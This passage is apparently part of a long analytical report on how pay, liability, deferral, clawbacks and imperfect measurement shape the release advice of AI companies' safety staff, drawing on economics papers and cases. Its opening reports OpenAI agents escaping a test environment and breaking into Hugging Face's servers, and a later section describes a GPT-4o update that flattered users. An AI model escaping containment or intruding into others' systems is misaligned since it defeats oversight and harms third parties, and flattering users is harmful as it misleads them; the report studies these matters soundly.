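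The two audiences clashed most plainly in October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told he had been fired for how he did it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

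The dismissals could change the advice OpenAI gets even if its account of them is entirely right, because the advice depends on what the remaining staff believe. The three researchers feared that the way the company talked about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Colleagues who share that fear have a new reason to recommend a release they doubt. Departures also change who gives the advice. If the people who most value their standing with outsiders resign, those who stay will on average care more about leadership's opinion.

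Leadership could collect some recommendations anonymously and compare them with signed ones to find out which fear is stronger. If advisers recommend more releases anonymously, fear of being blamed for a failure made their signed advice too cautious. If they recommend fewer, they were afraid to object. Anonymity would be difficult in small teams, and the comparison would not measure the effect of equity, which advisers keep whether or not they sign.

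### Whose losses set the target

Even with perfect information about advisers, leadership would have to decide how bold the advisers should be. The ideal cutoff is again *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is 90 percent for a company that gains 1 from a successful release and loses 9 from a failed one. If a failure also causes other people a loss of 90, the total loss is 99 and the ideal cutoff for society is 99 percent. The company therefore accepts up to a 10 percent chance of failure, although anything above 1 percent is too risky for society.

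An adviser with a cutoff of 95 percent is then too cautious for the company but too bold for everyone else. Suppose this adviser's career gains 1 unit ($100,000) from a success and loses 19 from a failure, with no other stake. By the earlier formula, a success bonus of 1.11, or $111,000, would lower the cutoff to 90 percent. If confidence is spread evenly between the two cutoffs, the extra releases have an average chance of success of 92.5 percent. On average, the company gains 0.925 × 1 − 0.075 × 9 = 0.25 from each, before the bonus, while society as a whole loses 6.5. The bonus would work as the company intended, and most of the damage would fall on people with no say in the contract.

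Liability law can close this gap by making the company pay for harm to others. The share it expects to pay depends on how often victims can sue and win, and on how much of the harm the damages cover.

| Share of outside harm the company pays | Company's loss from a failure | Company's cutoff | Chance of failure it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| One-ninth | 19 | 95% | 5% |
| One-quarter | 31.5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
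| One-half | 54 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| All | 99 | 99% | 1% |

Once the company expects to pay for more than one-ninth of the outside harm, it wants a cutoff above 95 percent, so it has no reason to offer this adviser a success bonus.

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer proposed a liability rule of this kind in the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline in November 2026, and Targeted News Service dates the release of the discussion draft to December 2. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft as making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit that description. The gap is widest for third parties because, unlike customers, they can't negotiate a contract or buy from someone else. The description fits less well when a person deliberately uses a model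 to make a weapon, which is one of the harms that safety staff test for.

Besides allowing lawsuits, the draft would have government evaluators inside the companies test models before staff or the public could use them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promised civil penalties for violations and room for states to adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A penalty for breaking a safety rule can apply before anyone is hurt, whereas a damages claim requires harm. The bill is not law, and Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

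Other proposals also concentrate on who can sue. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee argues that otherwise "society is left to pay the costs of companies' decisions". In Europe, the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive left gaps that the member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

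No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. If the company in the example would go bankrupt after paying 45 of the 90 in outside harm, full liability has the same effect as liability for half, and the company still accepts a 1.8 percent chance of failure. The disasters that OpenAI's framework covers start at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the damage from a large one could exceed the value of almost any AI company. Liability also affects the adviser only indirectly, by changing the cutoff leadership wants and by making the adviser's shares lose more value after a failure.

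Even companies known for caution have reason to resist rules that raise their costs. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He argues that it was much weaker than an existing proposal and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. This opinion piece is about lobbying and is not evidence of how Anthropic decides on its own releases, but it suggests that a company with a strong interest in safety may still not want the cutoff that society would choose.

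### When caution is the mistake

So far the calculation has counted the public's losses but not its gains. A company captures only part of the value of a useful model. Patients, students and small businesses may get far more from it than they pay, and the Judiciary Committee's summary mentions advances in medicine and science. If a successful release is worth 11 to everyone together, instead of the 1 that the company earns, society's cutoff is 99/110, or 90 percent. The company's target then matches society's even without liability, and an adviser who insists on 95 percent is too cautious for both.

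Full liability would make matters worse in that case. At 95 percent confidence, society could expect 0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 99 = 5.5 from a release, but the company would expect 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, so it would not release the model.

Drug regulation has the same problem, because the patients whom a bad drug harms are easier to identify than those who die waiting for a good one. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimated how strict American drug trials should be to do the least total harm. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing. They found this too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and estimated that the best figure was 24 to 28 percent. For prostate cancer the standard was too lax, and the best figure was 1.2 to 1.5 percent. An AI company's advisers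 could likewise be too cautious about a medical assistant and too bold about a model that can break into computer networks.

Safety staff may well lean towards caution. People who choose this work probably worry about disasters more than most, and someone who privately considers a failure 999 times as bad as a success is good won't recommend a release unless they are at least 99.9 percent confident it will succeed. The reports that OpenAI's staff write for the Safety Advisory Group cover dangers and safeguards, so someone who reads only those reports learns little about what the public would lose from a delay.

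A competitor's plan to offer a similar model soon does not by itself justify a lower cutoff, though advocates of release often argue that it makes caution pointless. If the competitor's model would bring half of the benefits and half of the harm anyway, withholding this one gives up only half the benefit and prevents only half the harm. Halving both *G* and *L* leaves the cutoff, *L*/(*G* + *L*), unchanged. The competitor's plans justify a lower cutoff only if its model would be more dangerous in use, or if people would use it less when a safer one was available.

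The loss from caution also depends on what the company does instead of releasing. Suppose further tests would show for certain whether the release would go badly, but the delay would lose a tenth of the benefits to society. Releasing immediately then gains only 1.1 over waiting if it goes well, and the cutoff rises from 90 percent to 99/100.1, or 98.9 percent. If the tests would reveal nothing, the delay loses a tenth of the benefits for no gain, and the cutoff stays at 90 percent. Restricted access can reduce the loss from caution in a similar way, as with OpenAI's Daybreak programme for vetted defenders.

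## Outcomes that arrive late

Investors can react to a release on the day it happens, and the adviser's colleagues form an opinion within weeks, but evidence of harm can take months or years to appear. Lukyanov and Vlasova analyse a single recommendation whose result, pay and effect on reputation all arrive together, so their bonus formula includes no dates. A real contract must at least specify when the company will accept that a release went well.

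### When delay changes the advice

In the first example, with a career gain *S* of $100,000 and a career loss *F* of $400,000, a success bonus of $300,000 gives a cutoff of 50 percent. Suppose all of this now happens three years later. The adviser treats a dollar due in one year as worth 90 cents today, which makes their yearly **discount factor** 0.9. Three years multiply every gain and loss by 0.9³, or 0.729:

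*c* = 0.729*F* / (0.729*S* + 0.729*b* + 0.729*F*) = *F* / (*S* + *b* + *F*).

The 0.729 cancels, so the cutoff is still 50 percent. Delay changes the advice only when it affects some of the gains and losses more than others:

| What arrives three years late | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Bonus, career gain and career loss | 50% |
| Bonus only | 56% |
| Bonus only, and the adviser has a 60% chance of still being eligible | 63% |
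| Career loss only | 42% |

A bonus has less influence on the adviser when it is paid late, as researchers also found when they deferred the bonuses of loan officers in India. Delaying a career loss makes the adviser more willing to recommend risky releases. This could easily happen at an AI company if colleagues give the adviser credit for a smooth launch long before any harm could have appeared.

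When career effects arrive late, shares that the adviser can sell at launch also have more influence. Without a success bonus, an immediate gain of $50,000 on those shares lowers this adviser's cutoff from 80 percent to 70 percent if the career effects are immediate, and to 66 percent if they are three years away.

### The price of a three-year wait

Suppose leadership wants to give advisers a success bonus that is worth $100,000 to them today, but will pay it only after three years and only to people who still work there. If an adviser has a 60 percent chance of staying that long, the bonus must be

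$100,000 / (0.9³ × 0.6) = about $229,000.

Sixty percent is plausible. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. If people kept leaving at the same rate, 72, 69 and 55 percent would remain after three years. These figures cover all staff, and safety researchers may well leave at a different rate.

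Excluding people who leave saves the company no money on average, because paying $229,000 to the 60 percent of successful advisers who stay costs the same as paying $137,000 to all of them. It also makes the advice depend on people's career plans. To keep the cutoff at 50 percent in the first example, the company would have to offer a deferred bonus of $686,000. An adviser who is 90 percent sure of staying would then recommend a release at 42 percent confidence or higher, while one with a 30 percent chance of staying would require at least 62 percent. The company could also avoid paying by dismissing the adviser in the third year. Letting former staff keep their claims to the bonus removes both problems, but it also removes a reason to stay.

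The model may leave before the adviser does. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from outside developers in July 2025, less than five months after its release, and Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus after about 22 months. Suppose a flawed model has a 3 percent chance of causing visible harm in each month of use. Out of a hundred flawed models, 14 would have caused harm after five months, 49 after 22 months and 67 after three years. A company that retired its models after five months and counted a clean record as a success would pay the bonus for 86 of the hundred. (Some harm never comes to light at all, however long the company waits.)

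This is less of a problem for failure protection. A company can pay it as soon as a release goes badly, which is also when the adviser's reputation suffers, so delay discounts the payment and the loss at the same rate. The protection would also have to cover former staff, since a failure can damage their reputation after they change jobs.

### How long to wait

In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) ask when an employer should pay for work whose consequences appear gradually. Waiting gives the employer better evidence of whether the employee worked carefully, but it costs more because employees are usually more impatient than employers and want extra money for a late payment. In the 2019 working paper, the basic answer is to wait until the evidence no longer improves faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of waiting grows.

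Take a safety researcher who can test a model carefully or carelessly. Let *h* be the extra rate at which visible harm occurs each year after careless testing, and *d* the difference between the researcher's yearly discount rate and the company's. If harm can strike at any time with equal likelihood, the best date to pay is

*T* = ln(1 + *h*/*d*) / *h*.

With *h* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.1, the company should wait about 3.6 years. If harm appeared four times as fast, it should wait about 1.5 years.

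That calculation applies when the bonus only has to make careful work worthwhile. Someone with good offers elsewhere must receive a certain amount anyway, and the company can use all of it as an incentive. Suppose the researcher's bonus must be worth $200,000 to them and careful testing takes $50,000 more effort than careless testing. The company then only has to wait until careless testing would have reduced the chance of a clean record by a quarter, which takes seven months with the same *h*. AI researchers have plenty of offers, so the theory implies fairly short waits for them. However, the theory is about hidden effort and doesn't cover how confident an adviser should be before recommending a release.

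### Milestones and staged money

Investors in young companies deal with slow results by investing in stages. Wolf (2018), in *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, cites a sample in which 72.8 percent of venture capital contracts used staged funding. The investor pays for a first stage, such as building a prototype, and pays for the next only if the founder completes the first.

In Wolf's model, both good and bad projects can pass the first stage, but only a good one can finish the second. The best contract rewards founders who pass early with more time to finish, which is valuable only if the project eventually works. Founders who pass late get more of their reward in cash at the milestone, and the investor may replace them if they are very late. These results assume that everyone sees each success as soon as it occurs.

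Gomes, Gottlieb and Maestri (2016), in *Experimentation and Project Selection*, describe a simpler arrangement for an investor who knows a project's chances but not what the founder could earn elsewhere. The investor guarantees funding until a set date, whatever the results, and continues after that only if the project has produced high revenue at least once. Both sides must be able to see the revenue.

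Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) describe a third kind of contract in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*. They model a researcher working on a project that may be impossible, whose effort and ability the employer can't see. In one version of the contract, the researcher pays a fee at the start and earns a bonus for succeeding before a deadline. In the other, the employer pays at the start and the researcher gives some of it back for each period without a success. They compare the second version to a clawback, the recovery of pay already received, and show that the two versions are equivalent.

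The bonus has to rise as months without a success make it less likely that the project is possible. Suppose the project has an even chance of being possible, and a month's work costs the researcher $10,000 in effort and succeeds 20 percent of the time if the project is possible. A one-month contract then needs a bonus of $100,000 to make the work worthwhile. In the last month of a six-month contract, the bonus must be about $203,000, because five months without a success have lowered the chance that the project is possible to about 25 percent.

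Halac and colleagues also point out that payment dates don't matter if both sides discount the future equally. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, $100,000 now and about $137,000 in three years are worth the same to both. But the fee and the repayments can leave the researcher with a loss. If limited liability prevents such a loss, the researcher typically stops work too early.

The contract needs a success that the employer can observe or the researcher can prove. A working prototype fits well because it first works on a particular day. A safe release has no such day, only more months without harm. Each of those months makes people more confident in the release, which also removes the reason for a rising bonus.

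AI companies can still release a model in stages, first to a few vetted users and later more widely. Suppose the limited release lasts three months. A safe model passes 95 percent of the time, since a false alarm occasionally stops one, and a flawed model passes 70 percent of the time, because a small group of careful users often misses the flaw. The company pays the adviser $100,000 if the model passes.

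This milestone bonus is worth $92,500 on average to an adviser who is 90 percent confident that the model is safe, and $82,500 to one who is only 50 percent confident. If the company could wait and pay only for models that were safe, the same two advisers would expect $90,000 and $50,000. The milestone bonus therefore mostly rewards getting a model into the trial. Passing the trial is also weak evidence of safety, because it raises confidence in the model from 50 percent to only 58 percent.

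An adviser who helps design the trial can also make it easier to pass. With fewer users and a narrower set of tasks, safe models might pass 99 percent of the time and flawed ones 95 percent. The bonus is then worth $97,000 to an adviser who is 50 percent confident that the model is safe. A pass would raise that confidence to only 51 percent.

Before the trial starts, the company could have someone else set the conditions for passing. It could also follow Wolf's treatment of early finishers by paying nothing at the milestone but making the adviser eligible for a larger bonus if the wide release goes well, though this brings back the long wait.

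Releasing a model in stages might make advisers less cautious even without a bonus. If a failure in front of a few vetted users reduces the adviser's career value by 2 units instead of 4, and a success still adds 1, the cutoff for recommending a limited release falls from an 80 percent chance of success to 67 percent. If the gain from success is also halved, the cutoff stays at 80 percent.

### Bonuses that banks hold back

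Banks have the most experience with late outcomes, because a bad loan or trade can look profitable for years. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration Reform* (2025) sets out the current British rules for bank staff who can expose their employer to serious risk. Banks must hold back 40 percent of each such employee's bonus up to £660,000, and 60 percent of anything above that, for at least four years. They can reduce the withheld amount if they discover misconduct or a failure of risk management, and regulators expect them to freeze payments during an investigation.

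The regulator chose four years partly because its own data showed that 70 percent of the bad outcomes of risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. No comparable figures seem to exist for AI releases.

On a bonus of £1 million, the bank must defer £468,000, but it can release that in equal yearly instalments over four years. By the fourth year it holds only £117,000, although more than a fifth of bad outcomes come to light in that year.

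British banks must also be able to claw back bonuses they have already paid. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the clawback period remains at least five years, or seven for senior managers. At an AI company, a clawback would let advisers receive their bonus at launch. It is compatible with limited liability as long as the company takes back only the bonus and not the salary.

If a company pays a bonus at launch and can reclaim it later, the adviser has the use of the money in the meantime. Suppose the company pays $100,000 and reclaims it three years later if the release has gone badly. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the repayment costs the adviser $72,900 in today's terms. Even an adviser who is certain that the release will fail therefore gains $27,100 by recommending it, whereas a bonus deferred until the outcome is known would be worth nothing to that adviser. If the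 company recovers the money only half the time, because former staff have spent it or moved abroad, the gain rises to about $63,600.

A government could require AI companies to defer the bonuses of their safety staff. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022) analyzes this kind of rule and concludes that it often fails, because employers can change the rest of the contract. In the paper's model, shareholders want too little care from a bank's managers because they expect the government to bail the bank out. A deferral rule doesn't change what the shareholders want, and they can raise the bonus to make up for the delay or move some of the pay into salary.

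Hoffmann and colleagues found that moderate deferral reliably leads to more care only when managers have good offers elsewhere. Very long deferral always leads to less care. Getting more care from a manager takes a larger bonus, and larger bonuses cost more to delay, so shareholders settle for less care. Adding a clawback on bonuses doesn't help, because shareholders can respond by paying more in salary.

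An AI company could respond in the same way. If a new rule delayed only the $300,000 success bonus by three years, the company could bring the cutoff back from 56 percent to 50 percent by raising the bonus to about $412,000. For banks, Hoffmann and colleagues prefer rules that make shareholders bear more of the losses. Liability for harm to third parties would have the same effect on an AI company.

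### Advisers who are slow to admit failure

Long waits create another problem if the adviser is the first to learn that something has gone wrong. In Halac and Kremer (2018), *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, a manager runs a project of unknown quality and privately sees any losses, while outsiders see only whether the project continues. The longer it continues, the better outsiders think of the project and the manager. The manager ends the project if bad news comes early, but after a certain date has too much reputation to lose and continues a project they know is bad.

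In the paper's illustration, a project earns 0.75 a year, a bad one also suffers losses averaging 1.8 a year, and a perfect reputation is worth 1.2 a year. Continuing a project known to be bad therefore loses an average of 1.05 a year. Outsiders start out 60 percent confident in the project. After about ten months without an admission of failure, they are 87.5 percent confident, and the manager's reputation is worth 1.05 a year, enough to offset the loss from continuing a bad project. From then on, the manager hides any bad news. About 21 percent of bad projects get that far without a loss.

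The problem gets worse when projects are better on average. If outsiders start out 75 percent confident that a project is good, the manager begins hiding bad news after less than six months, and 43 percent of bad projects last that long. Fewer projects are bad, but the share of all projects that are bad and continue rises from 8.6 to 10.7 percent. Halac and Kremer also show that publishing imprecise information about a project's quality at the start can make the problem worse, because a favourable report leads managers to stop admitting failure sooner.

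*Reputation Concerns in Risky Experimentation* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2020) finds that less able people may keep a losing project going in the hope of seeming more able.

A safety researcher who monitors a model after recommending it could end up in a similar position. If the researcher notices a serious fault in the usage logs a month before the bonus is due, they would give up $229,000 by reporting it immediately but might keep the money by waiting a month. Failure protection would make it easier for the researcher to admit the fault.

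The manager in this model can hide bad news forever because nobody else sees it. Halac and Kremer note that if bad news sometimes became public, the manager would eventually have to stop. An AI company could make bad news harder to hide by having people who did not recommend the release monitor the model afterwards.

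## Outcomes with many causes and imperfect measures

Even monitors who had no part in a recommendation can get its outcome wrong. They may blame a model for a cyberattack that used some other tool, or clear it of one it helped with. Suppose the company records the wrong outcome with probability *e*, however the release really went. An adviser with confidence *p* can then expect a recorded success with probability

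*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

With *e* at 0.2, an adviser who is 50 percent confident in a release still has a 50 percent chance of a recorded success, but one who is 90 percent confident has only a 74 percent chance. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24, so the difference in expected bonus between good and poor proposals falls by 40 percent. With *e* at 0.5, every release has a 50 percent chance of being recorded as a success, so the adviser expects the same bonus for recommending any of them.

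### Bonuses based on a faulty record

In the first example, a success adds $100,000 to the adviser's career and a failure costs $400,000. If those career effects follow the true outcome and only the bonus depends on the record, the cutoff becomes

*c* = (*F* − *e* × *b*) / (*S* + *F* + (1 − 2*e*) × *b*).

| Success bonus | Cutoff with no errors | With 20% errors | With 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
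| $100,000 | 67% | 68% | 70% |
| $300,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $800,000 | 31% | 24% | 0% |
| $2 million | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Measurement errors have little effect when bonuses are small, but they make large bonuses dangerous. With a 20 percent error rate, a release that is certain to fail still earns the bonus a fifth of the time. A $2 million bonus is then worth $400,000 on average to an adviser who knows the release will fail. This offsets the career loss, so the adviser recommends every release.

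Errors also reduce the savings from paying after failures instead of after successes. With a 20 percent error rate, the company records more releases as failures, and the saving at a 50 percent cutoff drops from $150,000 to $90,000 per recommendation.

When disasters are rare, much smaller error rates matter. If advisers are 99.9 percent sure that a release won't cause a disaster, and the company is wrong 1 percent of the time when it records whether one did, about ten in eleven recorded disasters are false. An explosion is easy to notice, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answers made any difference to the person who caused it.

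### What errors do to reputation

Observers who know that the record is unreliable will read less into it. Let *W* be the number of recommended releases that went well and *B* the number that went badly, counted separately for high- and low-ability advisers (H and L). By Bayes' rule, a recorded success multiplies the odds that an adviser has high ability by

[(1 − *e*)*W*(H) + *eB*(H)] / [(1 − *e*)*W*(L) + *eB*(L)].

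For a recorded failure, *e* and 1 − *e* swap. In the earlier example with 400 cases, high-ability advisers had 70 successes and 30 failures, and low-ability advisers had 55 and 45. If 20 percent of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the recorded successes are 62 and 53. A recorded success then raises an adviser's reputation from 0.50 to 0.54 instead of 0.56, and a recorded failure lowers it to 0.45 instead of 0.40. The adviser with 50 percent confidence now expects to lose 0.007 in reputation by recommending, down from 0.020, so errors also remove much of the caution that the bonus was meant to overcome.

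Lukyanov and colleagues give a different formula in the appendix to their September 2025 draft. It averages the effect of a success with the inverse of the effect of a failure. They state that reputational effects vanish as the error rate approaches one half, but their formula doesn't produce that result. With the numbers above, a coin toss that came up "success" would raise an adviser's reputation to 0.58, more than a genuine success does.

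Even with the correct formula, the effects disappear only if both kinds of adviser recommend releases equally often. In the draft's example with a 20 percent target rate, high-ability advisers recommend 20 percent of releases and low-ability advisers recommend 30 percent. Recommending a release would then lower an adviser's reputation from 0.50 to 0.40 even if the recorded outcome were pure chance, so a company can't remove career concerns just by keeping poor records.

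### Causes outside the adviser's control

Even an accurate record of a release's outcome can be a poor measure of how good the advice was. A sound model may cause harm because another team left a safeguard switched off or because an attacker stole a password. Suppose such problems ruin one release in five, however good the model is. If the company and the adviser's colleagues treat every failure alike, an adviser without a bonus will recommend a release only when certain that the model is sound, instead of at 80 percent confidence. Lowering that cutoff to 50 percent then requires a bonus of $500,000 instead of $300,000.

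The company could save the extra $200,000 by investigating failures, provided that failures with outside causes affect neither pay nor reputation. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) analyses a similar case, in which a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs, but some breakdowns start in components he can't control. The best contract pays him more if one of those components failed than if one he can control did.

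This is an application of the **informativeness principle**. Extra information is worth using in a contract if and only if it reveals something about what the worker did that the result alone does not. Even imprecise information is worth using if it meets this condition and costs nothing to collect and use. If a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take, the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions, so the insurer should charge a fixed amount per burglary and cover the rest. Similarly, if a safety researcher's judgement affects whether a release fails but not how badly, the researcher's pay shouldn't depend on the size of the damage.

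The principle concerns hidden effort by people who dislike risk, so it doesn't automatically carry over to advice. Holmstrom also noted that it can fail if the employer considers only a limited class of contracts, and success-only bonuses are such a class. According to Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb's *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014), better measurement may be worth very little under limited liability when the incentive problem is mild. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, studied workers who must also report honestly when a project is ready. They too found that whether a measure belongs in the contract depends on how severe the incentive problem is.

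A larger difficulty is that an adviser is supposed to weigh outside dangers before recommending a release, whereas a repairman doesn't choose which machines people run. Suppose two models are each 90 percent likely to be sound, but attackers have a 10 percent chance of ruining the first release and a 60 percent chance of ruining the second. The second release then has only a 36 percent chance of going well. If the company excuses failures caused by attackers, an adviser with a $300,000 bonus will recommend both. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) similarly argues that oil executives' pay should usually keep some link to the oil price because they have to consider it when they invest.

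### Comparing similar releases

A company can learn about outside causes of harm by looking at what happened to other companies' models. Suppose a powerful new method of attack appears during one release in five. A sound model causes harm 5 percent of the time without the new method and 60 percent of the time with it. For a flawed model, the figures are 40 and 90 percent. If half of all models are flawed, knowing only that a model caused harm raises the probability that it is flawed from 50 to 76 percent. That probability is 89 percent if similar models had no trouble in the same months, and 60 percent if the new method hit them too.

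Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, show when pay should depend on such comparisons. When luck tends to help or hurt two workers together, the employer should reward the one who does well while the other does badly. When good luck for one tends to mean bad luck for the other, the employer should reward them for succeeding together. Shared luck doesn't change who wins a contest with a single prize.

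Comparing advisers can also hide problems they should have noticed. If every company relies on the same inadequate test, their models may all fail for the same reason, and each adviser will look no worse than the others. Comparison also can't account for causes that affect only one company, such as a weak security team. AI companies release few frontier models, and these differ in their abilities, safeguards and users, so there may be only two or three similar releases to compare with an adviser's own.

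Holmström warns that paying people for doing better than others also discourages them from helping one another. A researcher who found a way around every company's safeguards could earn more by fixing it quietly than by warning the rest. Fleckinger and colleagues find that workers in such schemes would be better off if they all agreed to make no effort, which gives them a reason to collude.

### Credit and blame in a team

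Often the company can't tell who contributed what, even within one release. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups whose employer sees only their combined output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof that no formula for dividing all of a team's output among its members makes them all work as hard as they should.

Suppose five people can each do work that costs them $10,000 in effort and adds $30,000 to a shared total. If they split the total equally, each receives only $6,000 of the value they add, so nobody does the work. No other way of dividing the total would get all five to work either. If one person slacks off, the total drops by $30,000, but nobody knows who it was. To deter slacking, the formula would therefore have to take at least $10,000 from each of the five, or $50,000 altogether, which is more than the total dropped.

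An outside owner can solve this by promising each person $12,000 if the total reaches the full $150,000 and nothing otherwise. Someone who slacks off then saves $10,000 but loses $12,000. However, anyone who expects a colleague to slack off has no reason to work either. The scheme also assumes that full effort always produces the full amount, which is not true of AI releases. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the scheme doesn't generally work for people who dislike risk.

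Equity has the same weakness as equal shares, but it is far more severe. An employee who owns 0.01% of an AI company gains $100 for every $1 million their work adds to its value.

Free riding mainly affects how hard people work on the evidence, but sharing responsibility can also change what they recommend. Suppose five advisers jointly recommend a release and split the career effects equally, so each gains $20,000 from a success and loses $80,000 from a failure. If the company still pays each of them a $300,000 success bonus, their cutoff for recommending a release falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. Dividing the bonus by five as well restores the cutoff to 50 percent, but the company would need to know in advance how the advisers would share the blame.

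### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users complained that it had begun to flatter them, a kind of excessive agreement that AI researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI later said that its automated evaluations and A/B tests, in which some users try the new version while others keep the old one, had generally looked good before the launch. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed it. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

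Suppose a single adviser had recommended this update and was due a success bonus. Withholding the bonus would seem fair because the company had to withdraw the update, but the adviser could reply that the measured results were good, that other people had chosen what to measure, and that the flattery came from the training. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' judgment. That mistake could have been the adviser's or leadership's, and it isn't clear from the published account which.

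Under the informativeness principle, the company should consider the testers' doubts when it judges the recommendation, because they were part of the evidence available at the time. But if pay depended on recorded doubts, people could protect themselves by recording a vague doubt about every release. This was also an easy case, because users noticed the problem quickly and the company published an explanation.

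The A/B tests measured whether users liked the update, and in the short run they apparently did. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI decided to launch because of these results. A bonus for getting an update through the tests would have paid out for this update.

### Paying engineers for launches

Liu and colleagues study bonuses of this kind. An engineer develops a new feature, such as a change to a website, and decides whether to run an A/B test, which uses both the engineer's and the company's resources. The company launches the feature if the measured improvement meets a fixed statistical threshold. With the usual threshold, a feature that has no effect passes 2.5 percent of the time by chance.

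The company can pay a **launch bonus**, which is a fixed amount for every feature that launches, or a **value share**, which is a percentage of what the feature is worth in the long run. If the feature does harm, the value share becomes a charge, up to a limit.

A large launch bonus encourages engineers to test worthless features. If a worthless feature passes its test 2.5 percent of the time, a $40,000 bonus is worth $1,000 on average to an engineer who tests one, which is more than the $500 in effort that the test costs. A $1,000 bonus works much better because testing a worthless feature then earns only $25 on average. A feature whose true benefit is twice the typical measurement error passes about 52 percent of the time, so testing it earns about $516 and is still worth the effort.

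A value share avoids false positives if the company can charge the engineer for any amount of harm. The engineer's share of the value should then equal their share of the testing costs. Suppose a test costs the engineer $2,000 and the company $8,000, so the engineer's share is 20 percent. A feature has a 40 percent chance of launching and earning $100,000, and a 10 percent chance of launching and losing $400,000. The expected gains and losses cancel, so running the test loses $10,000 on average. The engineer expects to gain $8,000, pay $8,000 in charges and spend $2,000 on the test, so they don't run it. If the company can charge at most $30,000, the expected charge falls to $3,000, and the engineer runs the test for an expected profit of $3,000.

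The best contract depends on what the company already knows. In the model, a feature has a known ordinary value with some probability, and otherwise a value that only the engineer knows. Liu and colleagues look for the contract that guarantees the company the largest share of the profit it could have made with the engineer's knowledge:

| Ordinary value of a feature | Limit on charges | Best contract |
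|---|---|---|
| Zero or low | Any | Launch bonus only |
| Almost enough to justify a test | Any | Launch bonus or value share, depending on the numbers |
| Enough to justify a test | Low | None guarantees a positive share |
| Enough to justify a test | Medium | Both together |
| Enough to justify a test | High | Value share only |

The launch bonus does well in the first row because a better feature only makes the engineer more likely to collect the bonus. With a value share, a better feature also increases the payment, which leaves less for the company. When the ordinary value is high, the danger comes from features that might be moderately harmful, because these sometimes pass the test while very harmful ones almost never do, so the engineer needs to bear some of the loss.

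Even with a medium or high limit, the guarantee can disappear if the engineer bears much of the testing cost. If the engineer bears very little of it, the company can keep nearly all of the profit. If the company needs a guarantee only for clearly profitable features, the best contract in the high-value cases includes a launch bonus whenever any guarantee is possible. If the engineer privately knows a whole range of possible values, no contract of this kind guarantees a positive share in every case, but a contract that uses both payments can guarantee one for sufficiently profitable features.

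This engineer chooses whether to run a test, and a fixed rule then decides the launch. A safety adviser has more influence, because the adviser's recommendation is part of the launch decision and the adviser may have helped design the tests. If leadership accepts four recommendations in five and can't tell strong ones from weak ones, a launch bonus is worth the same to the adviser whether the AI model is safe or dangerous. The analysis also gives the engineer no reputation to protect, so it omits the adviser's main reason for caution.

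Frontier models probably belong in the lower half of the table, since an ordinary one is valuable enough to release. Under limited liability, as defined for advisers, the company can't charge advisers anything for a harmful release. Frontier models are therefore closest to the row in which no combination of launch bonus and value share guarantees the company anything. The company's profit also doesn't include harm to the public.

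## Outcomes that are never observed

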